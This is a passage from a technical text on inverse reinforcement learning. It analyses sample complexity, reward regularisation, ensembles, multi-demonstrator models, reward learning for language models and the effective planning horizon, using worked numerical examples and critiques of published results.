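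Misspecification can change the effective dimension $d_\star$. Suppose three roads take 10, 15 and 20 minutes, travel time is the only feature, and $\beta = 1$. A driver takes the fastest road on half of all days and the slowest on the rest. The best weight is zero, which gives each road a probability of one third. Her travel times have a variance of 25, while the fitted policy's have a variance of 16.7, so $d_\star$ is 1.5 instead of 1. If she always took the middle road, the best weight would still be zero, but her travel times would have no variance and $d_\star$ would be zero. The fit would be worse, however, with an approximation error of 1.10 natural-log units per trip instead of 0.41.

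Random transitions can raise the effective dimension far more. Suppose a driver chooses between roads of 18 and 20 minutes, with a weight of −1 per minute and $\beta = 1$. She takes the faster road 88% of the time, which gives travel time a variance of 0.42. A random delay that has a standard deviation of 5 minutes and is the same on either road adds 25 to the variance but gives no information about her preferences, so the curvature stays the same. The effective dimension of this single feature rises from 1 to about 60.

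Maximum likelihood avoids this problem in principle, because it scores only the demonstrator's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect it to restore the dependence on $d$ in well-specified problems. But its loss is nonconvex when transitions are random, and it is not known whether any practical algorithm can achieve the best rate in that case.

The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which grows with $d_\star$ and $1/\lambda_\star$ and can be very large for a nearly deterministic expert. If the driver's weight were −5 per minute, she would take the slower road about once in 22,000 trips, and the curvature would be about 2,300 times smaller than before. A few hundred trips would show that she prefers the faster road but not how strongly. A second version of the theorem has no minimum sample size but has larger constants. Both versions cover only linear rewards, and neither has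 been tested in experiments.

The $1/n$ rate for divergence is consistent with the $1/\sqrt n$ bounds on return because, by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $D$ can change the expected return by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ times the range of the return. If $D$ is about $d/(2n)$, reducing this bound to a tenth of the range takes about $d/(4\times0.1^2)$ trajectories, which is 125 for 5 features and 12,500 for 500. Halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories.

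The logarithmic requirement for value matching, 495 trajectories for 500 features, is also compatible with the much larger figure of 12,500 because the two are for different goals. Value matching needs only accurate feature totals, which are enough to match the return under any reward in the class. Predicting trajectories also protects against rewards outside the class, such as an unmeasured dislike of left turns.

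Foster, Block and Misra (2024) obtained the same $d/n$ rate for cloning with a policy class built from $d$ features, so inferring a reward has no automatic statistical advantage over cloning with the same number of parameters.

### When the smaller class predicts better

For large $n$, classical statistics gives the average excess divergence as $d_\star/(2\beta n)$. If the effective dimension is $\beta d$, the total error of a linear class is approximately

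$$\text{floor}+\frac{d}{2n},$$

where the floor is the approximation error. Compare a class of 5 features whose floor is 0.2 natural-log units per trip with a class of 500 features that contains the expert's reward:

| Demonstrations | 5 features, floor 0.2 | 500 features, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.210 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 0.205 | 0.500 |
| 1,240 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 2,500 | 0.201 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.025 |

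The two errors are equal when $0.2 + 5/(2n) = 500/(2n)$, which gives $n = 495/0.4$, or about 1,240. The small class predicts better below that number, even though it is certainly wrong. Beyond it, more data hardly improves the small class, because nearly all of its error is the floor of 0.2.

The calculation assumes that the effective dimension is proportional to the number of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for well-specified problems with deterministic transitions, which could include the large class but not the small one. The assumption matters little for the small class, because tripling its effective dimension moves the crossover only to about 1,210. Random transitions matter more, because if they double the effective dimension of both classes, the crossover doubles too. Halving the floor also doubles the crossover, and a designer rarely knows the floor in advance.

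The formula is also unreliable at small $n$. In the earlier example with 100 states and 500 choices, the table has 100 free reward differences, so the formula predicts an error of $100/(2\times500) = 0.10$ per choice. The actual expected error was infinite without a limit on the fitted differences, and about 0.12 when they were capped at 3. With 50 observations per state, the formula's prediction of 0.01 is about right.

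The large class in the table above has the same problem. If each trip is a single choice between two roads and the trips differ enough in their features, then whatever the 500 choices are, some setting of the 500 weights fits them perfectly. Maximum likelihood then drives the weights towards infinity, so the errors of 1.000 and 0.500 in the first two rows are too low. Even at 1,240 trips, the large class has only about 2.5 choices per weight. Without a penalty or a limit on the weights, it would probably need more trips than the formula predicts before its error fell below that of the small class.

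## Penalties, priors and ensembles for flexible reward models

A class with 500 weights can work with far fewer demonstrations if a penalty on the reward stops the weights from growing without limit. Researchers call this *regularisation*, but they also use the word for terms that keep the policy random, such as the entropy bonus in the soft-optimal model. The two are easy to confuse because both appear in the same objective.

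### Regularising the reward and regularising the policy

Let $\psi$ be a penalty on rewards and $\Omega$ a penalty on policies that concentrate their probability on few actions. Regularised IRL then solves

$$\max_{r}\;\Big\{J_\Omega(r,\pi_E)-\max_\pi J_\Omega(r,\pi)-\psi(r)\Big\},\qquad J_\Omega(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

If $\Omega$ is strongly convex, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, so a constant reward no longer explains every expert but only one who minimises $\Omega$. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this uniqueness result to derive a reward that makes any given expert uniquely optimal:

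$$t(s,a)=\Omega'(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_E}\big[\Omega'(s,a')\big]+\Omega(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)),$$

where $\Omega'(s,a)$ is the derivative of $\Omega$ with respect to the probability of action $a$, taken at the expert's policy. For the entropy bonus with $\beta=1$, this is $\log\pi_E$, the copying reward. Jeon and colleagues also prove that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under every such $\Omega$, so policy regularisation removes the constant rewards but not the rest of the ambiguity.

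It doesn't prevent overfitting either. In the earlier example, an expert chooses $a$ over $b$ 70% of the time in each of 100 states, and we record five choices per state. In about 17 states all five choices are $a$, and the fitted reward difference is infinite. Suppose we replace the entropy bonus with a version of Tsallis entropy, $1-p_a^2-p_b^2$. The optimal probability of $a$ is then $\frac12+\frac{\Delta}{4}$ for a reward difference $\Delta$ between −2 and 2. Any difference of 2 or more now fits five choices out of five perfectly, so the fitted reward can be finite, but the fitted policy still never takes $b$ in those states.

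The strength of the policy regulariser affects predictions only if something also limits the reward. With an unrestricted reward table, tripling $\beta$ triples the fitted rewards and leaves the predictions unchanged. If reward differences can't exceed 3, an action can have a probability of at most 95% with $\beta=1$ and 73% with $\beta=3$.

### Gaussian priors and norm bounds

The most common reward penalty is the sum of the squared weights. It has a Bayesian reading: subtracting $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ from the log-likelihood gives the most probable $\Delta$ under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a state where all five choices are $a$, the penalised objective is

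$$-5\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{5}{1+e^{\Delta}}=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ the solution is $\Delta=1.18$, so the predicted probability of $a$ is 76%. The table gives the estimate for other priors. Its last column is the expected log-likelihood per new choice, averaged over all 100 states and assuming the same prior for every state.

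| Prior standard deviation | Estimate after 5 out of 5 | Predicted share of $a$ | Score on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | $\infty$ | 100% | $-\infty$ |
| 10 | 4.67 | 99% | −0.81 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 89% | −0.68 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 76% | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 62% | −0.66 |
| 0 (all rewards equal) | 0 | 50% | −0.69 |

A very weak prior makes the estimates finite, but they still predict worse than a coin toss. The best prior in the table has a width close to the true difference of 0.85. A designer wouldn't know that difference, but held-out data can help to set the width. Even that prior doesn't reach the −0.61 of a single parameter shared by all states, because it pulls each estimate towards zero separately, without using data from other states. The prior also never changes an estimate's sign, so in the 16 or so states where $b$ happened to be chosen more often, a planner that takes the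 action estimated to be better makes the same mistake with or without the prior.

The prior biases the estimate. If exactly 70% of the recorded choices in a state are $a$, the estimate with $\sigma=1$ is 0.45 after 5 choices, 0.77 after 50 and 0.84 after 500. The bias fades because the likelihood grows with the data and the prior does not. A hard bound, by contrast, causes a permanent approximation error. If the designer requires $|\Delta|\le0.5$, the predicted probability of $a$ can never exceed 62%. A fixed penalty subtracted from the *average* log-likelihood also causes a permanent error, because its effective strength grows in proportion to the number of choices $n$. To match a fixed prior, this penalty has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

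The usual squared penalty for neural networks is weight decay. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) treats it as the logarithm of a prior on the network's parameters. Weight decay limits the rewards only indirectly, because how a network's weights affect its outputs depends on its architecture.

### Sparse rewards

An L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights from the log-likelihood. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would raise the log-likelihood at a rate greater than $\lambda$, so the fitted reward tends to be sparse. In the example with five choices per state and $\lambda=1$, the fitted difference is 1.39 after five choices of $a$, 0.41 after four, and zero after three or two. The penalty removes the wrong preference in the 13 or so states where $b$ was chosen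 three times out of five, but also the right preference in the 31 states where $a$ was. The expected score on new choices is −0.67, slightly worse than with the best Gaussian prior in the table, because the true reward isn't sparse.

L1 penalties are better suited to problems where only a few of many features matter. Even then, they may select an irrelevant feature if, for example, a single weight on it explains all of a driver's choices while the true reward needs three weights.

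Penalties on a reward table also choose among rewards that fit the data equally well. In the footbridge example, the true reward was 10 for walking into the office and zero for everything else. A shaped version, with −0.9 and −1 for waiting, led to the same behaviour. The absolute values of the entries sum to 10 for the true reward and 1.9 for the shaped one, and their squares sum to 100 and 1.81. Penalising either sum therefore favours the shaped reward, which sends the commuter to the barrier forever once the bridge closes. A penalty on the number of non-zero entries would favour the true reward, which has one such entry while the shaped reward has two, but penalties of this kind are much harder to optimise. Shrinking a reward can improve predictions in the original environment while making the reward less suitable for a new one.

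### Smoothness priors

A Gaussian process prior connects the states. It treats the rewards of any set of states as jointly Gaussian and makes them more strongly correlated when the states have similar features. A typical covariance between the rewards of states $i$ and $j$ is

$$k(f_i,f_j)=\sigma^2\exp\left(-\frac12\sum_k\lambda_k\,(f_{ik}-f_{jk})^2\right),$$

where $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ in state $i$. If $\lambda_k$ is zero, the prior ignores feature $k$. If it is large, states that differ in that feature are nearly independent.

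Suppose the reward differences in two similar states each have a prior standard deviation of 1 and a prior correlation of 0.9. The expert took $a$ five times out of five in the first state and twice out of five in the second. Separate priors give estimates of 1.18 and −0.22. The joint prior gives 0.71 and 0.44, because the stronger evidence from the first state makes the second estimate positive. If the expert had never visited the second state, the joint prior would give an estimate of 0.9 × 1.18 = 1.06 there, whereas a tabular reward with separate priors would leave it at zero.

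*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) used a prior of this kind and learned the $\lambda_k$ from the demonstrations. It subtracted $\sum_k\log(\lambda_k+1)$ from the objective to favor rewards that ignore most features. This is also a sparsity penalty, but it limits which features the reward can depend on rather than the size of the reward.

A smoothness prior can make the learned reward too smooth. The Binaryworld benchmark of Wulfmeier and colleagues was built around abrupt changes in reward. Each cell of a grid is red or blue, and a state's nine features are the colours in the 3-by-3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If one cell changes in a pattern with four blue cells, the reward always changes too, becoming negative in five of the nine possible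 cases and zero in the other four. A prior that assumes similar patterns have similar rewards is therefore wrong in all nine cases.

### What a reward penalty does to the policy

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out how any convex penalty on a reward table affects the final policy. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair, and $\rho_E$ the same quantity for the expert. They prove that fitting a penalised reward and then training a soft-optimal policy on it, with $\beta=1$, gives the solution of

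$$\min_\pi\;-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\sup_r\Big\{\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of the penalty. (Ho and Ermon write the result for costs, which are negative rewards.) The term $\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)$ is the expert's largest advantage over the learner under any reward, after subtracting the penalty for using that reward. A penalty on rewards therefore determines how far the learner may depart from the recorded behaviour, and at what cost:

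| Penalty on the reward | Resulting measure of mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite, unless all visit frequencies agree |
| Infinite outside linear rewards whose weights have Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature totals |
| Infinite outside weighted averages of the features | Largest gap in any single feature |
| Adversarial penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence between visit frequencies |

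Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a learner with no penalty on the reward must avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings, even when the pair is missing only for lack of data. Restricting the reward to one of two linear classes gives the apprenticeship learning method of Abbeel and Ng or that of Syed and Schapire. Both are easier to use at scale but vulnerable to missing features.

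Ho and Ermon designed the adversarial penalty to lie between these extremes. It allows any positive reward and charges, on average over the expert's state-action pairs,

$$g(r)=r-\log\left(1-e^{-r}\right).$$

The expert's net gain from a reward of $r$ on such a pair is therefore $r-g(r)=\log(1-e^{-r})$, which never exceeds zero. Raising the reward from 3 to 6 adds only 0.05 to this gain, so extreme rewards on the recorded behaviour barely improve the fit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the table is the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to their average. It can be estimated with a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's steps from the expert's.

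This penalty softens the requirement to match the sample, but the divergence is still smallest when the frequencies agree exactly. The entropy bonus can now affect the learner's choices. In a one-step choice where the expert took $a$ five times out of five, minimising the divergence minus $w$ times the entropy makes the learner take $b$ 29% of the time with $w=1$, 0.1% with $w=0.1$, and never with $w=0$. Without the reward penalty, the learner never takes $b$, whatever the entropy weight.

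Ho and Ermon set the weight on the entropy bonus to zero for every task except Reacher, a simulated arm, where a weight of 0.001 gave a small but statistically significant improvement with four trajectories. The bonus therefore can't explain their method's success on the other tasks. A more likely reason is that the classifier was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which tends to give similar scores to similar state-action pairs.

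### Comparisons of linear and flexible rewards

Levine and Koltun compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process on a simulated arm with two joints. The true reward had a peak in the centre of the workspace, four pits around it and a penalty on effort. They measured how much true reward the learner lost from 32 new starting positions. A linear reward can express the true one if it has 25 suitable bump-shaped features. In a related navigation task with the same kind of reward and features, the linear version needed fewer examples than the Gaussian process. On the arm, the Gaussian process was the only method that learned the reward from the position of the arm's tip alone. Which type of reward worked better therefore depended on how much the designer had already built into the features.

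They also used the Gaussian process to learn three driving styles from 13-second human demonstrations in a simulator. For an aggressive driver, the average speed under the learned reward was 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h in held-out demonstrations. For a tailgater, it was 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3 km/h, though the learned and demonstrated driving both stayed close behind other cars most of the time. The test did not include a linear model for comparison, so it shows only that the flexible reward captured the styles approximately.

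Wulfmeier and colleagues added neural networks to the comparison. They sampled demonstrations from the optimal policy, replaced 30% of the actions with random ones, and tested each learned reward both in the training world and in newly generated ones. In Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid, the reward depends on the distances to objects of two colours, which a linear reward couldn't capture. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and a network with two hidden layers matched it as the number grew. In Binaryworld, the network accurately recovered the abruptly changing reward, while the Gaussian process learned an overly smooth one and was inaccurate on colour patterns absent from its training data.

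Wulfmeier and colleagues then added objects of irrelevant colours to Objectworld. Both flexible reward models were robust to these, but the network overfitted slightly more, and they suggested dropout and ensembles as remedies. A deeper network that used the raw map instead of the designed features needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) tried to combine the flexibility of a neural network with the data efficiency of a Gaussian process. Their model transforms the features with one Gaussian process and applies a second to the result. States with similar rewards can therefore end up close together even if their original features are far apart. The objective penalizes divergence of the learned transformation from its prior, so nobody has to set a separate penalty strength by hand.

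In Objectworld, the deep version did better than the ordinary Gaussian process in both the training and the new worlds, and its advantage was clearer with more data. In Binaryworld, both did well in the training worlds, but the deep version did significantly better in new ones. It also came closest to the optimal policy in a highway simulation where the reward for speed depends on how near the police are. These results are good evidence that learning the features helps, but not that the penalty in particular does, because Jin and colleagues changed the model class and the training method together. They also compared the model only with linear methods and the ordinary Gaussian process, not with Wulfmeier's network.

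Ho and Ermon ran a larger comparison on nine control tasks, with about 50 state-action pairs from each expert trajectory. The two linear methods and the adversarial method used the same policy network and the same amount of interaction with the environment. On three simple tasks, including balancing a pole, the linear methods usually came close to the expert, and the adversarial method did better still. The gap was much wider on the simulated robots. The adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on these tasks, while both linear methods did worse than random actions on the four-legged Ant. On Humanoid, the adversarial method matched the expert with every dataset size tested, whereas behavioural cloning stayed below 60%. However, cloning needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher. All these tests used the expert's own environment, so they measure imitation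 and not whether the rewards transfer.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages several separately trained reward models. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used five networks to reduce overfitting on simulated robots. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and fits a reward whose totals agree with the ranking. Each network trained on its own random set of 5,000 pairs of short clips. Before averaging the five outputs, the researchers divided each by its standard deviation so that no network would dominate because of its scale.

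Averaging helps only with errors that the models don't share. If each of $M$ models has error variance $v$ and any two have errors with correlation $c$, the variance of the average is

$$v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{M}\right).$$

If each model's error has variance $v$, the average of five models has error variance $0.2v$ when the errors are independent, but $0.84v$ when their pairwise correlation is 0.8. All five T-REX networks learned from the same demonstrations. Averaging can reduce errors from random starting weights or the choice of clips, but if every good demonstration happens to pass the canal, all five networks may learn to reward the canal.

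Brown and colleagues note that the rankings were another protection. A constant reward gives equal totals to clips of equal length, so it can't rank one above another. Poor demonstrations also cover states that an expert would avoid. On the Half-Cheetah and Hopper robots, T-REX learned to travel further than the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality, but its results on Ant were weaker. The main results measure the whole method, so they don't show how much the ensemble contributed.

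Brown and colleagues also tested the method on eight Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration in seven. In Breakout it scored 221 to the best demonstration's 32, but in Hero it scored 0 to 13,235. In Pong, they found that the reward had overfitted to the poor demonstrations and favoured long games without a clear winner. The policy still scored −2, better than the best demonstration's −6, so a good score doesn't prove that the reward is right.

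### Demonstrators who differ

When several people provide demonstrations, a single reward may be too restrictive and a separate reward for each person too flexible. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give demonstrator $i$ the reward

$$r_i(s,a)=r(s,a)+\epsilon_i(s,a),$$

where $r$ is shared and $\epsilon_i$ is a personal deviation. The method, IRLEED, also estimates how consistently each person follows $r_i$. Without a further restriction it could set the shared reward to zero and put everything in the deviations, so for neural rewards Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise the squared outputs of $\epsilon_i$.

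The example with five choices per state shows why this can work better than shrinking towards zero. Suppose the 100 states are 100 people, and the shared preference is 0.85. For someone who chose $a$ twice out of five times, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 gives an estimate of 0.16 if it is centred on 0.85, and −0.22 if it is centred on zero. Centring the prior on the shared preference corrects the sign for this person, but someone who chose $a$ only once would still get a negative estimate of about −0.29.

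In the simulated control tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani created demonstrators with biased rewards, random actions or both, and compared IRLEED with IQ, the method it extends. In Lunar Lander with both kinds of error, when both methods could practise in the environment, IRLEED scored 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return and IQ scored 0.68 times. With clean demonstrations and no practice, IRLEED scored 0.98 and IQ 0.99. In the Atari game Space Invaders, combining simulated and human demonstrations raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 but left IQ's almost unchanged at 755. On Hopper, IRLEED beat IQ on a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, but did worse than it did with the good ones alone.

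Beliaev and Pedarsani set the penalty's strength to 0.01 in the simulated control and Hopper experiments. They didn't test the method without the penalty, so the gains may come mainly from modelling each person's bias and consistency. Extra flexibility for each demonstrator doesn't always help. In Vaidheeswaran and colleagues' Arctic shipping data, adding eight numbers per vessel made predictions for new vessels worse.

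The causal-invariance penalty of Ovinnikov and colleagues addresses the case where a reward absorbs the habits of particular experts. For a reward $\psi^\top\varphi$ with learned features $\varphi$, the penalty for expert $e$ is

$$\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi]\,\right\rVert^2,$$

the squared gap between that expert's average feature totals and the model's. If one courier takes the canal path and another the park, a feature for closeness to the canal leaves a gap for both, even if the model matches their average. Progress towards the destination is common to both couriers and leaves no such gap. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards features that the experts share. It requires labels that say which expert produced which recording.

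Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested the invariance penalty in a grid world where three groups of experts took different routes and one group supplied most of the data. Rewards learned with no penalty or with a squared penalty of strength 0.001 overfitted to the recorded routes. The invariance penalty recovered a reward that accounted for all three groups, and it worked better at a strength of 0.05 than at 0.01. In a second grid, a Lipschitz penalty, which limits how quickly the reward can change with its inputs, gave a tidier reward but did not capture the experts' shared movement towards the goal.

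For the robot tasks, they recovered rewards from ten trajectories per environment with the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. They then trained new policies from scratch after changing the robots' body masses:

| Robot | No penalty | Lipschitz | Causal invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
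| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Smoothness alone, imposed by a Lipschitz penalty, accounted for most of the improvement on Walker2D, Hopper and Half-Cheetah. The invariance penalty did no better than the Lipschitz penalty on Hopper, and its lead on Half-Cheetah was much smaller than the variation between runs. On Humanoid, the Lipschitz penalty harmed performance considerably. With two other adversarial methods, the invariance penalty had the highest average in all ten comparisons, though some of those policies barely moved. It made no significant difference to the policies trained alongside the reward in the original environment, so it helped only after the dynamics changed.

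These scores are optimistic because the researchers chose the best-performing penalty strengths separately for each environment. They tried 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for the invariance penalty but only 1 and 10 for the Lipschitz penalty. They say the method's main limitation is that the right strength depends on the data and the environment. The robot demonstrations are also a weaker test of conflicting habits than the grid worlds, because their differences came from random noise added to a trained policy's actions.

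### Rewards learned from demonstrations for language models

In work on language models, the state is a prompt and the action is an answer. The policy regulariser is usually not entropy but the KL divergence from a base model $\pi_0$, the model before this stage of training. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain, the optimal policy for a reward $r$ is then

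$$\pi_r(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'\mid s)\,\exp\big(r(s,a')/\beta\big)},$$

and one can fit $r$ by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated answers. A constant reward now reproduces the base model, so it explains only an expert who answers as the base model does. With an unrestricted reward, the best fit is $\beta\log(\hat p/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\hat p$ is the frequency of each answer in the demonstrations. This gives the same policy as imitating the demonstrations directly, which is another case of the copying result.

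Overfitting can be severe in this setting because a dataset often has just one answer per prompt. A reward table would put all the probability on that answer and provide no information about other prompts. A reward network has to share information between prompts, and penalties can limit how far its predictions depart from the base model's. Suppose the base model gives answer $a$ a probability of 90% and the only alternative, $b$, 10%, but all five demonstrations are $b$. With $\beta=1$ and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on the reward difference, the fitted probability of $b$ is 53%. With the same data and prior, it is 76% if the base model makes the two answers equally likely. The reward penalty pulls predictions towards the base model, so it helps only if the base model's probabilities are more accurate than those fitted to the few demonstrations alone.

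The designer can also limit how often the reward model gives a score. Scoring only the whole answer gives the model fewer chances to overfit than the dense scoring in the experiments on expert reasoning, but provides less information about which step went wrong.

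## The planning horizon as a control on overfitting

A designer can shorten the learner's planning horizon instead of limiting the reward directly with penalties or priors. This means fitting the reward with a lower discount factor than the expert's. A discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so 0.99 gives about 100 steps and 0.9 gives about 10.

In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yiqing Xu (not the Xu cited for the Rademacher bounds), Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that a shorter planning horizon can give a policy closer to the expert's, even when the expert plans further ahead. They argue that a short horizon reduces overfitting because it leaves the learner fewer policies to choose from. The experimental evidence for the finding is stronger than the theoretical support for this explanation.

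### The argument in planning

The explanation comes from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. In their main argument, a planner knows the reward but estimates the transition probabilities from data. With a discount factor of zero, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward whatever the transitions are, so only one policy can be optimal if no two actions tie. As the discount factor rises, the set of policies that are optimal under some transition probabilities grows until it contains almost every policy. A larger set gives the planner more ways to fit errors in its estimates.

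Jiang and colleagues tested this on random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, scoring every policy with a discount factor of 0.99. As the planner's own discount factor rose, its loss in the estimated environment kept falling, while its loss in the real one fell and then rose. With more data, the best discount factor was higher. They did not establish how fast the number of policies grows. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this number is most useful if it grows gradually, but that it might jump abruptly.

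### The bound for inverse reinforcement learning

In the version by Xu and colleagues, the transitions are known and the reward is not. The learner sees $N$ state-action pairs from a deterministic expert with discount factor $\gamma_0$, and fits a reward $\hat R$ using a discount factor $\hat\gamma$. The loss is the largest shortfall, over all starting states, of the learner's policy from the expert's. Both policies are judged by the true reward and $\gamma_0$. Their Theorem 4.1 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

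$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{S\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $S$ is the number of states, and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that are optimal at $\hat\gamma$ for some permitted reward.

The first term, the estimation error, grows as $\hat\gamma$ rises because the denominator shrinks and, according to the paper, the policy class grows. The second term, the loss from planning with too short a horizon, shrinks as $\hat\gamma$ rises and reaches zero at $\gamma_0$. The sum of the two terms could therefore be lowest at an intermediate $\hat\gamma$.

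The proof starts from the feasible reward set of Metelli and colleagues, extended to an unknown discount factor. It bounds the error in the reward by the error in the estimated expert policy, then uses a concentration inequality to bound that policy error for every state and every policy in the class at once. It then multiplies the reward error by $2/(1-\hat\gamma)$ to get a loss of value, and adds the loss due to the shorter horizon.

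### The experiments

Xu and colleagues adapted two algorithms. Linear-programming IRL, which goes back to Ng and Russell, looks for a reward that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the expert's feature totals. They tested both on four kinds of task, each with nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move:

| Task | Grid | True reward |
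|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 by 10 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 by 15 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 by 10 | 3 or 1 at an object, depending on its colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 by 10 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on the colours of nearby objects |

The true discount factor was 0.99. For each of 10 random environments per task, 20 discount factors were sampled between 0 and 0.99. A reward was fitted with each one on 80% of the data, and the discount factor that made the fewest mistakes on the other 20% was kept. The final error was the number of states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert's.

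For both algorithms, the best discount factor was lower than the true one in every task and with every amount of data. With little data, the number of states with errors fell as the discount factor rose, then climbed sharply. Choosing the discount factor on held-out data gave clearly fewer errors than using 0.99, and almost as few as an oracle that trained on all the data and checked its choice on every state.

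The best discount factor was high with very little data, fell sharply as the amount of data increased, and then rose gradually. In Xu and colleagues' explanation, a long horizon helps when there are very few recordings because the learner must infer good actions in unvisited states near the visited ones, and this benefit outweighs the overfitting. With a moderate amount of data, overfitting matters more and a shorter horizon is better. With plenty of data, overfitting fades and longer horizons become useful again.

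### What the bound says in numbers

Take 100 states, 100 recorded pairs, a largest reward of 1, and a failure probability of 0.05. To give the theorem every advantage, suppose the class contains just one policy at every discount factor. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, the bound is then:

| Learner's discount factor | Estimation term | Horizon term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| 0.26 | 0.7 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
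| 0.5 | 1.5 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| 0.9 | 37.2 | 90.0 | 127.2 |
| 0.99 | 3,717 | 0 | 3,717 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every policy's value lies between 0 and 100, and no loss can exceed 100. The lowest value of the bound, 99.3, therefore rules out only losses between 99.3 and 100. A larger policy class loosens the bound. If the class contains all $9^{100}$ deterministic policies, the lowest value is 101, at a discount factor of zero.

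More data doesn't fix the argument for an intermediate horizon. If the policy class has the same size at every discount factor, an intermediate value minimizes the bound only when that minimum is above 50, half the largest possible loss. Even if the class contains a single policy, lowering the minimum to 50 takes about 553,000 recorded pairs, and with that much data the bound is smallest at 0.99, not at an intermediate value.

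The bound is loose, and its shape also doesn't match the experiments. More data shrinks the estimation term and leaves the horizon term unchanged, so the discount factor that minimizes the bound can rise or stay the same but never fall. In the experiments, it falls sharply at first. The extrapolation account also conflicts with the theorem, because it requires a longer horizon to reduce estimation error when data are scarce, while in the theorem a longer horizon always increases that error.

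### Whether a shorter horizon shrinks the policy class

At a discount factor of zero, the policy class already contains every deterministic policy, although Xu and colleagues state that it has one member there and grows as the discount factor increases. They permit any reward $r(s,a)$ that has a single best action in each state. For any deterministic policy, this includes the reward that equals 1 for the policy's action and 0 for every other, which makes that policy optimal at zero. Their appendix proves only that each *fixed* reward has one optimal policy at a discount factor of zero.

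The same reward also makes the policy optimal at every other discount factor, because the policy collects the maximum reward on every step. Under the paper's definition, the number of deterministic policies in the class therefore doesn't depend on the horizon. Jiang and colleagues had warned that if the reward could vary along with the transitions, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor. Their count works because the reward is fixed while the transitions vary.

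The linear-programming experiments used one reward per state, so a reward could not simply pay for the expert's action. The horizon still makes no difference to which policies a reward can explain. With a state-only reward, a policy $\pi$ is strictly optimal if its action leads to a better expected next state than any alternative $a$:

$$\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')>0,$$

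where $V$ is the value of following $\pi$. Suppose some function $V$ satisfies this in every state. Then for any discount factor $\gamma$ above zero, the reward

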